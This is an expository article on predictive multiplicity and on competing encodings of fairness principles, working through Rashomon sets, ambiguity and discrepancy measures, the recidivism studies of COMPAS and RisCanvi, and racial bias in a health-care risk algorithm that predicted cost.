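# Predictive multiplicity and competing encodings of fairness principles in algorithmic allocation

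## How equally good models and equally defensible rules select different people

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several machine-learning models predict an outcome about equally well overall but give conflicting predictions for the same person. Lenders, courts and hospitals use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, leaves prison early or enters a treatment programme, and they usually rely on a single model. They may therefore turn down someone whom they would have accepted using another model that is no less accurate, and accuracy gives them no reason to prefer the model they used.

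A similar problem can arise without prediction. An institution may adopt a principle of fairness, such as putting the worst off first, and then need a rule that a clerk or computer can apply. Several rules may fit the principle's wording and still select different people. Research on predictive models has produced exact measures of how many people the choice between models affects, and a range of remedies. Most of these measures only compare decisions about the same people, so researchers can calculate them as easily for fairness rules as for models, but it is harder to determine whether the results mean the same thing.

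### Many models for one dataset

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people witness the same incident and tell a court different stories about it. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of them give an error within 1 percent of the smallest. Breiman wrote out three possible equations of this kind, which have hardly a variable in common and so give different accounts of what matters for the outcome. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

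The effect is easy to reproduce on data that resemble a real decision. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to credit records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, to predict who would default on a loan. Accuracy on held-out records ranged from 69.7 to 73.8 percent, and each model's accuracy varied by about two points between tests. The models relied to different degrees on one variable, an external estimate of the applicant's risk. When the researchers scrambled it, the loss of a boosted decision tree model rose by 18 percent, while that of an additive risk model rose by 1 percent.

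Rudin and colleagues attribute predictive multiplicity partly to noise, meaning that the outcome is uncertain even to someone who knows every recorded variable. Loan default, reoffending and illness are all noisy in this sense. Noise makes a model's measured performance vary more from one sample of people to another, so a small lead on the training data is weak evidence that a model will do better on new people. Many models therefore remain reasonable choices.

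To study the candidates together, researchers collect them in a Rashomon set: all models of a given class whose loss lies within a chosen tolerance of the loss of the best model, or of some other baseline. In symbols,

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_0) + \epsilon \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models considered (for example, all decision trees up to a certain depth), $L$ is the loss, $f_0$ is the baseline and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. With the share of wrong predictions as the loss, a baseline that errs on 30 percent of people and a tolerance of one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 31 percent.

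The choice of baseline varies, and at a fixed tolerance, more models qualify when the baseline is weaker. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, allow it to be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart that emergency-room staff use to predict how severe an injury is. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, use the model with the smallest loss in the class. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) requires only that the baseline perform satisfactorily.

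A standard way to justify the tolerance, which can otherwise look arbitrary, is to base it on uncertainty about model performance. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably contains the model that will perform best in use. Developers can estimate how wide that is by resampling their data. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, likewise tie the tolerance to uncertainty in the baseline's performance. On this view, the models in the set count as equally good because developers cannot reliably rank them on the available evidence.

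A large Rashomon set may make no difference to the people subject to the decisions, because two models can rely on different variables and still make the same prediction about every person in the data. Marx and colleagues therefore reserve the term predictive multiplicity for cases where at least one model in the set predicts a different outcome from the baseline model for at least one person.

### Many rules for one principle

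Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti ran an experiment that shows how differently programmers can encode even a plain rule. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that would compare the record with the speed limit and issue mock tickets. The programmers all had the same facts and the same law, and speeding is an offence whatever the driver intended. Their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Robohub lists their paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, among those at the We Robot conference, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes the set-up.

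Much of the spread came from questions that a speed limit leaves open. A sensor produces a stream of readings, so a programmer has to decide whether ten readings in a row above the limit make one offence or ten. The programmer also has to decide whether to allow a margin, since police officers normally overlook a few miles per hour, and on hilly stretches the test car went over the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it.

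Each of these programs is an encoding, an executable rule that turns a standard stated in words into decisions. The encodings discussed here express a principle of fairness and determine who gets what. The specifier is whoever chooses the encoding an institution will use, whether a ministry, a hospital committee or a single programmer.

The defensible set of a principle contains only those encodings that someone could justify as a faithful reading of it. The programmers had no legal training, and a program that fines a driver again at every sensor reading is hard to defend as a reading of a speed limit. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to study written principles for language models, measuring how much a panel of "reasonable interpreters" disagrees about them. One of its examples is the instruction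 to minimize harm, which one reader may limit to physical harm while another includes harm to feelings or reputation. The panel is a set of interpreters rather than interpretations, but like a defensible set, it depends on a judgement about what is reasonable.

That judgement can be difficult, as support for jobseekers shows. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) describes two ways to allocate places on support programmes. One concentrates them on jobseekers whose resources fall below a fixed threshold. The other ranks jobseekers by hardship or social exclusion and starts with the worst off. The paper presents these as applications of different theories of justice, but an employment agency with a mandate to "put disadvantaged jobseekers first" could adopt either one and claim to have followed its mandate. Whether the two methods encode one principle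 or two depends on how specifically one interprets the mandate.

A model belongs to the Rashomon set if its loss is low enough. An encoding of a fairness principle has no loss to calculate, so someone has to argue that it fits the principle's wording. Two careful people can therefore disagree about which encodings are defensible, even when they start with the same principle and the same applicants.

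### Counting the people affected

Once the set is fixed, the same measures apply to either kind. Let $M$ be the set, $m_0$ the baseline (the member that the institution uses or intends to use), $n$ the number of people, and $m(i)$ the outcome that member $m$ gives to person $i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Marx and colleagues defined two measures for models. Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome differs from the baseline under at least one other member:

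$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}[m(i) \ne m_0(i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of outcomes that can change when one other member replaces the baseline:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{m \in M} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[m(i) \ne m_0(i)]$$

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. For ambiguity, one searches the whole set afresh for each person, looking for any member that would treat that person differently. For discrepancy, one has to pick a single replacement and count everybody whose outcome it changes. Ambiguity can never be the smaller of the two. (The word has a technical sense here. It is a share of people and does not refer to vague wording.)

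Marx and colleagues illustrate the gap between discrepancy and ambiguity with 100 cases in four equal groups and four linear classifiers. Each classifier gets only one group wrong, and it is a different group for each, so all four have an error rate of 25 percent. Any two classifiers disagree on the 50 cases that one or the other gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50 percent. But for every case, at least two classifiers disagree, so ambiguity is 100 percent. Ambiguity was also well above discrepancy in their first measurements on real data, which concerned recidivism scores.

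They also prove that accuracy limits discrepancy, which cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. When two yes-or-no predictions about a person conflict, exactly one is wrong, so the rate at which two models disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The four classifiers reach this limit, with a baseline error rate of 25 percent and a discrepancy of 50 percent.

A person whose outcome is the same under every member of the set is a stable case. With yes-or-no outcomes, the share of stable cases and the ambiguity add up to 1 whichever member serves as the baseline, because if two members disagree about someone, one of them must also disagree with the baseline. *Data as a Lever* (2025) defines ambiguity without a baseline, as the share of people about whom at least two members disagree, which gives the same number for yes-or-no outcomes. Discrepancy, however,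 depends on the baseline.

Neither measure rises consistently with the size of the set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied the random elements of training and found that the settings that produced the largest Rashomon sets did not necessarily produce the highest ambiguity. Ambiguity also levelled off at moderate tolerances, after which further models added few new disagreements.

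Ambiguity has an obvious weakness. A person counts in full if one model out of a thousand dissents. Self-consistency, which Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced, measures how evenly the set divides over each person. They trained 100 models on different subsamples of one set of criminal records and compared the results for two people. All 100 models predicted that the first would reoffend. They split over the second, for whom a model picked at random would have been about as good as a coin toss. Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn at random treat a given person alike. Cooper and colleagues defined it for models that come out of a single training procedure, and Singh and Castillo extended it to any finite set. If $K_1$ of the $K$ members say yes to person $i$ and $K_0$ say no, then

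$$\text{self-consistency}(i) = 1 - \frac{2 K_0 K_1}{K(K-1)}$$

The value is 1 for a stable case. For an even split, it is close to one half in a large set and somewhat lower in a small one, because the same member cannot be drawn twice.

All of this concerns final yes-or-no outcomes, but models that agree on those can still assign different risk scores. Watson-Daniels and colleagues show two classifiers that make identical yes-or-no predictions, although one puts one person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other puts it at 40 percent. This difference matters when an institution ranks people by score and gives its k places to the k highest, a procedure known as top-k selection.

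### Six applicants for three places

An invented example shows what the measures detect when applied to a set of encodings. Six people apply for three places on a support programme. Staff have scored each applicant from 1 to 10 for need and for the benefit a place would bring. The governing principle is "help those in need, but count what the help achieves".

The first specifier adds the two scores and selects the three applicants with the highest totals. The second multiplies the scores, which penalizes applicants whose two scores are far apart. The third reads the second half of the principle as requiring only that the help achieve something. All six applicants would gain at least a little, so this specifier ranks them by need alone. The fourth considers only applicants with a need score of at least 5 and ranks them by benefit.

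| Applicant | Need | Benefit | Sum | Product | Encodings that give a place | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | need ranking | 1/2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 | all four | 1 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | need ranking, need threshold | 1/3 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 | sum, product, need threshold | 1/2 |
| E | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 | sum, product | 1/3 |
| F | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 | none | 1 |

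With three places available, the sum and the product both select B, D and E. They order the remaining applicants differently, but this does not affect who gets a place. Similarly, two models can rely on different variables and make the same predictions. If there were a fourth place, it would go to F under the sum and to C under the product.

The need ranking selects A, B and C, and the need threshold selects B, C and D. With the sum as the baseline, switching to the need ranking adds A and C and removes D and E, which changes four outcomes. Switching to the need threshold replaces E with C, which changes two. Discrepancy is the largest share of outcomes changed by any one alternative, here 4/6. Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome changes under at least one alternative. These are A, C, D and E, so ambiguity is also 4/6. B gets a place under all three rules, and F never does.

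The two measures are equal here because one alternative, the need ranking, changes every outcome that any alternative changes. They differ when the need threshold is the baseline. Ambiguity is still 4/6, but discrepancy falls to 2/6 because no single alternative changes more than two outcomes. The sum and the product each swap C for E, and the need ranking swaps D for A.

Self-consistency distinguishes C and E, on whom the four encodings split evenly, from A and D, on whom they split three to one. It does not show which way the majority goes, so A and D have the same value even though three encodings reject A and three accept D. It also depends on which encodings are counted as separate. If the sum and the product are counted as one because they choose the same people, there are three encodings instead of four, and the values for A and D drop from 1/2 to 1/3, while ambiguity stays the same.

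The need ranking is also the encoding a critic would attack first. A has the greatest need and the least to gain, so a rule that puts A first arguably does not seriously "count what the help achieves". If the need ranking is removed from the defensible set, then with the sum as baseline only C and E remain in dispute, and ambiguity and discrepancy are both 2/6. A becomes a stable case because no defensible encoding would select A. F's stability depends on a similar judgement. A ranking by benefit alone would select D, E and F, and F is stable only because that ranking is excluded from the set for ignoring need.

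Developers train the models to predict the same outcome, such as whether a released prisoner reoffends, and that outcome can eventually be observed. The observed outcomes determine which models belong in the Rashomon set, the uncertainty in those outcomes justifies the tolerance, and the error rate limits discrepancy. The four encodings have no common target, so no record of past applicants could settle the dispute about the need ranking, and A's rejection under the sum is not a mistaken forecast about A. The formulas still yield 4/6 because they need only a list of decisions. The question for the cases, from recidivism scores to health-care priorities and written principles, is therefore whether equally accurate models and equally defensible rules are alike in more than form.

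## Recidivism risk scores: accurate models that disagree about individuals

Courts and prisons use recidivism scores to estimate whether someone will offend again. The competing models all forecast the same event from the same records, so their disagreements are the simplest form of predictive multiplicity. Two studies published six years apart seem to reach opposite conclusions about how serious it is. In the earlier study, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44 percent of people, while in the later one, two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen inmate 91 percent of the time. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers looked for competing models and which measure they reported.

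### Searching for a model that changes one prediction

Marx and colleagues used eight datasets from three American sources. The best known holds the records that the news organisation ProPublica gathered for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The researchers did not test COMPAS itself. They trained new linear classifiers, which add up points for facts such as age and prior offences and predict rearrest when the total passes a threshold. (Seven of the eight datasets record rearrest. The eighth records failure to appear in court.)

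For each person, Marx and colleagues looked for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction about that person. If its error rate is within the tolerance, the person counts towards ambiguity. If it is higher, no linear model in the Rashomon set gives that person a different prediction. They searched this way because training many models and comparing them may miss the ones that would change a particular person's prediction.

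They found these classifiers by integer programming, which is optimization where some variables can only take whole values. Each person has a variable that equals 1 if the classifier misclassifies that person and 0 otherwise. The solver chooses the point values that minimize the sum of these variables, under the condition that the person in question gets the opposite prediction. It repeatedly splits the possible solutions into smaller groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better solution than the best so far. The result is exact if the search finishes within the time limit, which was six hours for each measure. Otherwise, the search gives upper and lower bounds on the result. To measure discrepancy, they searched instead for the classifier that agrees with the baseline on the fewest people without exceeding the tolerance.

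On the main COMPAS dataset of 5,380 records, the baseline was the linear classifier with the lowest training error, 32.7 percent. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy 17 percent. The classifier that differed most from the baseline on the training data had a training error of 33.6 percent, and it also disagreed with the baseline on 15 percent of the test cases. It weighs the evidence differently, subtracting 7.5 points for a misdemeanour charge, for example, where the baseline subtracts 0.2. The 17 percent discrepancy was still far below the maximum of 66 percent possible at this level of accuracy.

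Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 percent, so recidivism data do not always produce severe multiplicity. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, the prediction depended on the choice of model for 72.9 percent of African Americans but 37.2 percent of white people.

Marx and colleagues also tried to choose among the models on the main dataset with a fairness criterion, minimizing the gap in accuracy between African Americans and everyone else, but 102 models came within one percent of the best on that criterion too. They recommend no general rule for choosing a model. They want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the error rate, and they suggest considering a favourable prediction for anyone about whom the models disagree. Singh and Castillo later tested a policy of this kind.

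### Who counts as a recidivist

The later study concerns RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Its full version has 43 items about an inmate, of which 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as level of education. The tool sorts inmates into low, medium and high risk. Staff use the result in their own evaluations, which judges consider when they decide on parole. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, reports that the point values for general recidivism date from 2017. The auditors found no documentation of how the developers had trained these values.

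RisCanvi often lacks recent training data because it takes a long time to establish who has reoffended. Courts are slow, and a return to prison doesn't prove that someone has reoffended, because they may be back for an offence that predates the first sentence. Singh and Castillo wrote an algorithm that applies the legal rules automatically. For each release, it goes through the person's court cases, skipping the one that led to the sentence just served. It looks for the earliest offence after the release in cases that ended in conviction, and uses the date of detention in cases of preventive detention. If the earliest date it finds is less than five years after the release, the person counts as a recidivist. The underlying definition also requires the person to enter prison for the new offence.

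Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of the labels and explained the errors. Singh and Castillo revised the algorithm until its labels matched the researchers' labels, and also validated it against the existing labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. They could then label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training set.

Like the speeding programs, this algorithm is one possible encoding of rules stated in words. Dribia Data Research found three definitions of recidivism in the Catalan records. The first counts a new entry into prison, on remand or under sentence, for an offence after release. The second also counts community sentences, and the third counts any new court case after the original sentence ends. The auditors used the second definition for general recidivism because it came closest to what RisCanvi is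 supposed to predict. Someone who receives a community sentence two years after release therefore counts as a recidivist in the audit but not in Singh and Castillo's data. The American datasets mostly use rearrest, which Singh and Castillo reject because an arrest is not a conviction and because arrest rates often differ between demographic groups.

Agreement with the existing labels shows that the algorithm follows the department's protocol, but not that the protocol is the best definition of reoffending. Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency do not capture this choice of definition, because developers train every model in the set on the same labels. Even in a purely predictive case, someone must decide what counts as reoffending before anyone can measure accuracy.

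### Seventy-eight scoring models

Singh and Castillo trained sparse integer scoring models. Each model assigns every item one of 13 whole-number point values between 0 and 100, and predicts recidivism if the total reaches a threshold. They coded the items so that a higher value always means more risk, so progress on an item can never raise an inmate's score. The training data covered all releases from 2010 to 2014 and the known recidivists among those released from 2015 to 2018. The test data covered the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024.

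After fitting an accurate model, they searched its Rashomon set for models with smaller error-rate gaps between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They measured gaps in the false positive rate, which is the share of non-recidivists whom a model labels as recidivists, and in the false negative rate, which is the share of recidivists whom it misses. For each rate, the program takes the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest values, and it minimizes the larger of the two differences. Comparing only these extremes requires far fewer constraints than comparing every pair of groups. The researchers kept all models within 5 percent of the smallest gap they had found. Ten runs from different starting points gave them 78 models at a tolerance of one percentage point.

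They also derived a lower bound on how much any such collection must agree, using only the models' error rates. Suppose that $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person. The other $K - r$ are right, so $r(K - r)$ pairs of models disagree. Averaged over everyone, $r$ equals $K$ times the models' average error rate, a number called $\mu$. For a given $\mu$, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible, with about $\mu$ models wrong about each person. This worst case gives

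$$\text{average self-consistency} \ge 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$. It corrects for the fact that the number of models that are wrong about a person has to be whole.

In Marx and colleagues' illustration, four classifiers are each wrong about a different quarter of the cases, and they reach this bound. Here $\mu$ is 1, so the bound is $1 - 3/6$, or one half, which is also the actual average. If all four were wrong about the same 25 cases, their error rates would be unchanged, but they would agree on every case.

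The formula gives about 54 percent for 78 models that each misclassify 35 percent of people, which was roughly the scoring models' error rate on the 2019 releases before the search for smaller gaps. The measured figure was 91 percent, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70 percent of the inmates.

Agreement was far above the bound because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people. If an inmate with a bad record never reoffends, most models are likely to misclassify that inmate, however they distribute the points. The points for many items varied widely between models. The models disagreed mostly about inmates whose scores were close to the threshold, where a small change in points can reverse the prediction.

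### Why the two studies found different amounts

Although two randomly chosen models had a 91 percent chance of agreeing, the 78 models were not unanimous about roughly 30 percent of the 2019 releases. This share is the pool's ambiguity. Ambiguity was 44 percent in the COMPAS data, so the difference between Catalonia and COMPAS on this measure is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Both figures use a tolerance of one percentage point, so tolerance does not explain the remaining difference. If anything, the Catalan tolerance was looser, because its baseline may have been weaker. Marx and colleagues started from the best possible linear classifier, while Singh and Castillo's solver ran out of time before proving its starting models optimal.

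The kind of search probably matters more. Marx and colleagues looked for the worst case for each person, whereas Singh and Castillo counted disagreements among models they had collected for their small error-rate gaps. Marx and colleagues also tried the simpler approach on the COMPAS data. They trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights and counted the conflicts among the competitive ones. Ambiguity came out at 10 percent instead of 44, and discrepancy at 7 percent instead of 17. Counting conflicts within a pool of models gives only a minimum for the whole Rashomon set, so the 30 percent in Catalonia is also a minimum. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they have not established whether some model in the set could reverse a given inmate's prediction, and they leave the case-by-case search to future work.

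The model classes differ too. Marx and colleagues allowed positive and negative weights of any size. In every Catalan model, an inmate who is at least as bad as another on every item must get at least as high a score, though the models can still differ in how they trade one item off against another. Singh and Castillo suggest that this restriction and the requirement of small error-rate gaps may have helped to limit disagreement, but they do not claim to have isolated the effect of either.

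Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that fairness requirements can also have the opposite effect, increasing disagreement between equally accurate models. In their simplest example, a model predicts "yes" for everyone above a threshold on a single variable. The most accurate threshold violates a limit on the difference in error rates between two groups. Under the limit, two other thresholds tie for the highest accuracy, and people between them get different predictions depending on which one the developer picks. Long and colleagues also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict student performance. Forests that differed only in their random starting values mostly agreed. After a standard correction for group fairness, predictions stayed consistent for about half the students, but for 20 percent they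 were comparable to a coin flip.

This does not refute Singh and Castillo's suggestion. In the threshold example, the fairness limit excludes the most accurate model, so less accurate ones become the best available. Singh and Castillo instead measured the tolerance from a model they had fitted without regard to error-rate gaps. With the cut-off fixed, a fairness requirement can remove models from the set but cannot add any, and removing models never increases ambiguity. The requirement could still lower average self-consistency if it removes the models that agree most. Finding out how much it contributed to the 91 percent would require comparing the 78 models with a pool collected without it.

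### Giving each inmate the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo propose resolving the remaining disagreement in the inmate's favour by giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. This policy predicts recidivism only when every model does. The table compares it with three alternatives on the 2019 releases. CatBoost is a more complex model, built from many decision trees, that Dribia Data Research recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of recidivists and the share of non-recidivists that a rule classifies correctly.

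| Rule | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost (average of ten runs) | 46.6% | 12.1% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| One scoring model (average of ten runs) | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| Lowest risk among 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% | 70.6% |

Compared with a single scoring model, the policy wrongly labels about 200 fewer people as recidivists and misses about 77 more who do reoffend. The rise in accuracy is weak evidence in its favour, because only 29 percent of this group reoffended and labelling everyone low risk would be right 71 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy, which would be 50 percent under that rule, barely changes. The policy had higher balanced accuracy, however, than combining the models' predictions, choosing a model at random for each inmate, or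 assigning the highest risk.

Part of the policy's success may have little to do with disagreement between models. The training data include recent recidivists but no recent non-recidivists, because a person can be confirmed as a non-recidivist only after five years out of prison. Singh and Castillo say that this helps to explain why the policy works, as does the low rate of reoffending among inmates. Any change that lowers predicted risk would offset some of the resulting overprediction. A single model with a higher threshold might therefore do about as well, and would be worth adding to the comparison.

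The lowest-risk policy looks much less lenient when compared with RisCanvi, the tool in use. It wrongly labels 27.8 percent of non-recidivists, while RisCanvi wrongly labels 5.2 percent. The auditors had found similar error rates for RisCanvi's full scale on a separate sample of people released in 2015, with 6.4 percent false positives and 81.3 percent false negatives. They explained that its cut-offs favour a low false positive rate, and they counted only a "high" result as a prediction of recidivism, so an inmate with a "medium" result did not count as a false positive. Much of the improvement over RisCanvi comes from identifying recidivists whom it misses. Someone who would not have reoffended could be worse off if RisCanvi were replaced, even by a policy that gives inmates the benefit of the doubt.

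The legal argument starts from *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should be resolved in the defendant's favour. Singh and Castillo argue that Spanish prison law itself recognizes the uncertainty, because it requires a final report with a "probability judgment" about the inmate's future behaviour. They also point out that inmates usually cannot see the scoring rule, so they have little means of contesting a result even though an equally valid model might have produced a less severe one. In discrimination claims under European Union law, the claimant must produce the initial evidence. The lowest-risk policy in effect gives inmates the outcome of a successful appeal in advance, without requiring them to know that another model exists.

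*Favor rei* normally applies to decisions about the accused, however, and a prison release decision also concerns possible future victims. Singh and Castillo accept that the policy trades off against public safety, and they limit their argument to punitive decisions, in which an overestimate harms the individual. Giving one inmate a low-risk label also takes nothing away from another, unlike giving out a place on a programme with limited capacity.

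Under the policy, different models determine the scores of different inmates. Each score still comes from a single model that staff can read, which is an advantage over combining all 78. Within a fixed pool, an inmate's progress can never raise the lowest score, because it cannot raise the score from any model in the pool. Retraining removes this guarantee. For example, if a new model gives less weight to education, an inmate who has completed a course since the last assessment may see no benefit.

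The policy's leniency also depends on how thoroughly the developers search for models. Adding a model can lower an inmate's lowest score but never raise it, so a larger pool moves more people into the low-risk group. With the exhaustive search that Marx and colleagues used, a single qualifying model would be enough to give a low-risk label to someone whom every model in a smaller pool had labelled a recidivist. A prison service that adopted the policy would therefore have to justify its tolerance and its search method as well as the principle of favouring the inmate, since all three affect who gets a low-risk label.

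## Selecting patients for a care programme: what to predict and whom to enrol

Unlike a prison service, a hospital with a fixed number of places on a care programme cannot decide every doubtful case in the patient's favour, because each patient it enrols takes a place from another. It also has a wider choice of what to predict. The Catalan definitions of recidivism differed in detail but all concerned new offences. A hospital that wants to help the patients in greatest need could predict their future medical bills or the number of illnesses they will have, and accurate forecasts of the two can rank patients quite differently.

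### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product.

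Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients who would gain most from the programme. To find them, it would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would gain most, so their software only has to forecast needs, which is simpler.

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

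At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold, one at a time, with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

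The software did not use race. It predicted a patient's total medical costs for the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients, an accurate forecast of their costs understated how ill they were.

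A model's target is the outcome it is trained to predict. Two accurate models of cost might disagree about many individuals, but both would tend to rank Black patients below equally ill White patients. Comparing models with the same target, as the recidivism studies did, would therefore not have exposed this problem.

The manufacturer still had reasons to predict cost. Insurers record it for every patient, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so the manufacturer could instead have predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. It could also have predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, since the programmes help patients manage them.

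Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model for each of these three targets, using the same method and the same patients, and compared the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores under each model. The models performed similarly, even on outcomes they had not been trained to predict. The largest difference was in costs, where the patients selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of the total and those selected by the illness model for 12.1 percent. The share of Black patients varied much more, from 14.1 percent under the cost model to 26.7 percent under the illness model.

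Even 26.7 percent is far below the 46.5 percent in the simulated correction. Part of the difference may be because the simulation compared patients by the illnesses they actually had that year, whereas the illness model predicted them using data from the year before.

Doctors corrected the scores only slightly when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

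The manufacturer later confirmed the bias on national data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers to build a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

"Enrol the patients in greatest need" is a principle of fairness, and each target is one way to encode it. Unlike the need and benefit scores in the example of six applicants, a hospital can observe these targets a year later, so developers can measure how accurately a model predicts each one. But they cannot determine from data on costs and illnesses which of the two is the right measure of need.

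Whether cost belongs in the defensible set depends on the programme's aim. A hospital that wants to reduce spending can reasonably start with the patients who will cost most. But cost is a poor measure for finding the sickest patients, because a sick person who cannot get to a doctor costs little. Obermeyer and colleagues write that any of the three targets could be justified as a measure of likely benefit, though they also call the effect of choosing cost a bias.

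### Ambiguity when places are limited

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, used data from the same hospital to test whether the choice of target affects more people than the choice among good models for one target. They first had to adapt ambiguity to a fixed number of places, since under the original definition two models can disagree simply because one selects more patients. A model that enrols 5 percent of patients and one that enrols 10 percent must disagree about at least 5 percent, even if they rank everyone identically. With top-k selection, every model selects exactly k patients, so if one model selects a patient whom another rejects, it must also reject someone whom the other selects.

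Top-k ambiguity can be defined in two ways. The first counts every patient whose selection changes under at least one other model in the Rashomon set, and divides by the number of patients. The second counts only patients who would lose a place the baseline gives them, and divides by k. Suppose 1,000 patients compete for 30 places. Six of the 30 patients selected by the baseline would each lose their place under at least one other model, and 14 of the patients not selected would each gain one. Ambiguity is then 20/1,000, or 2 percent, by the first definition and 6/30, or 20 percent, by the second.

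To find out whether a patient's selection can change, the researchers calculate the best or worst rank that any model in the Rashomon set gives that patient. They use linear models, which score patient $i$ by multiplying each feature in the list $x_i$ by a weight and adding up the results. The loss is the sum of squared prediction errors. The Rashomon set has a simple shape if the features are orthonormal, meaning that the columns of the data table have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Developers can transform ordinary features to meet this condition without changing which predictions a linear model can make.

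Let $w_0$ be the weights with the smallest loss. The errors of this best model are perpendicular to every feature, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. The loss of any other model equals the smallest loss plus the squared distance between the two models' predictions. With orthonormal features, that distance is the same as the distance between their weights:

$$L(w) = L(w_0) + \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

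A model is therefore within the tolerance $\epsilon$ exactly when $\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 \le \epsilon$, so the Rashomon set is a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ around the baseline weights $w_0$.

This makes many patients easy to classify. Within the ball, the gap between the scores of patients $i$ and $j$ can change by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$. If the baseline gives them 5 and 9 points and this limit is 3, the gap can shrink from 4 points to 1, but $i$ can never overtake $j$. If there are at least $k$ others whom a patient can never overtake, that patient gets no place under any model in the set.

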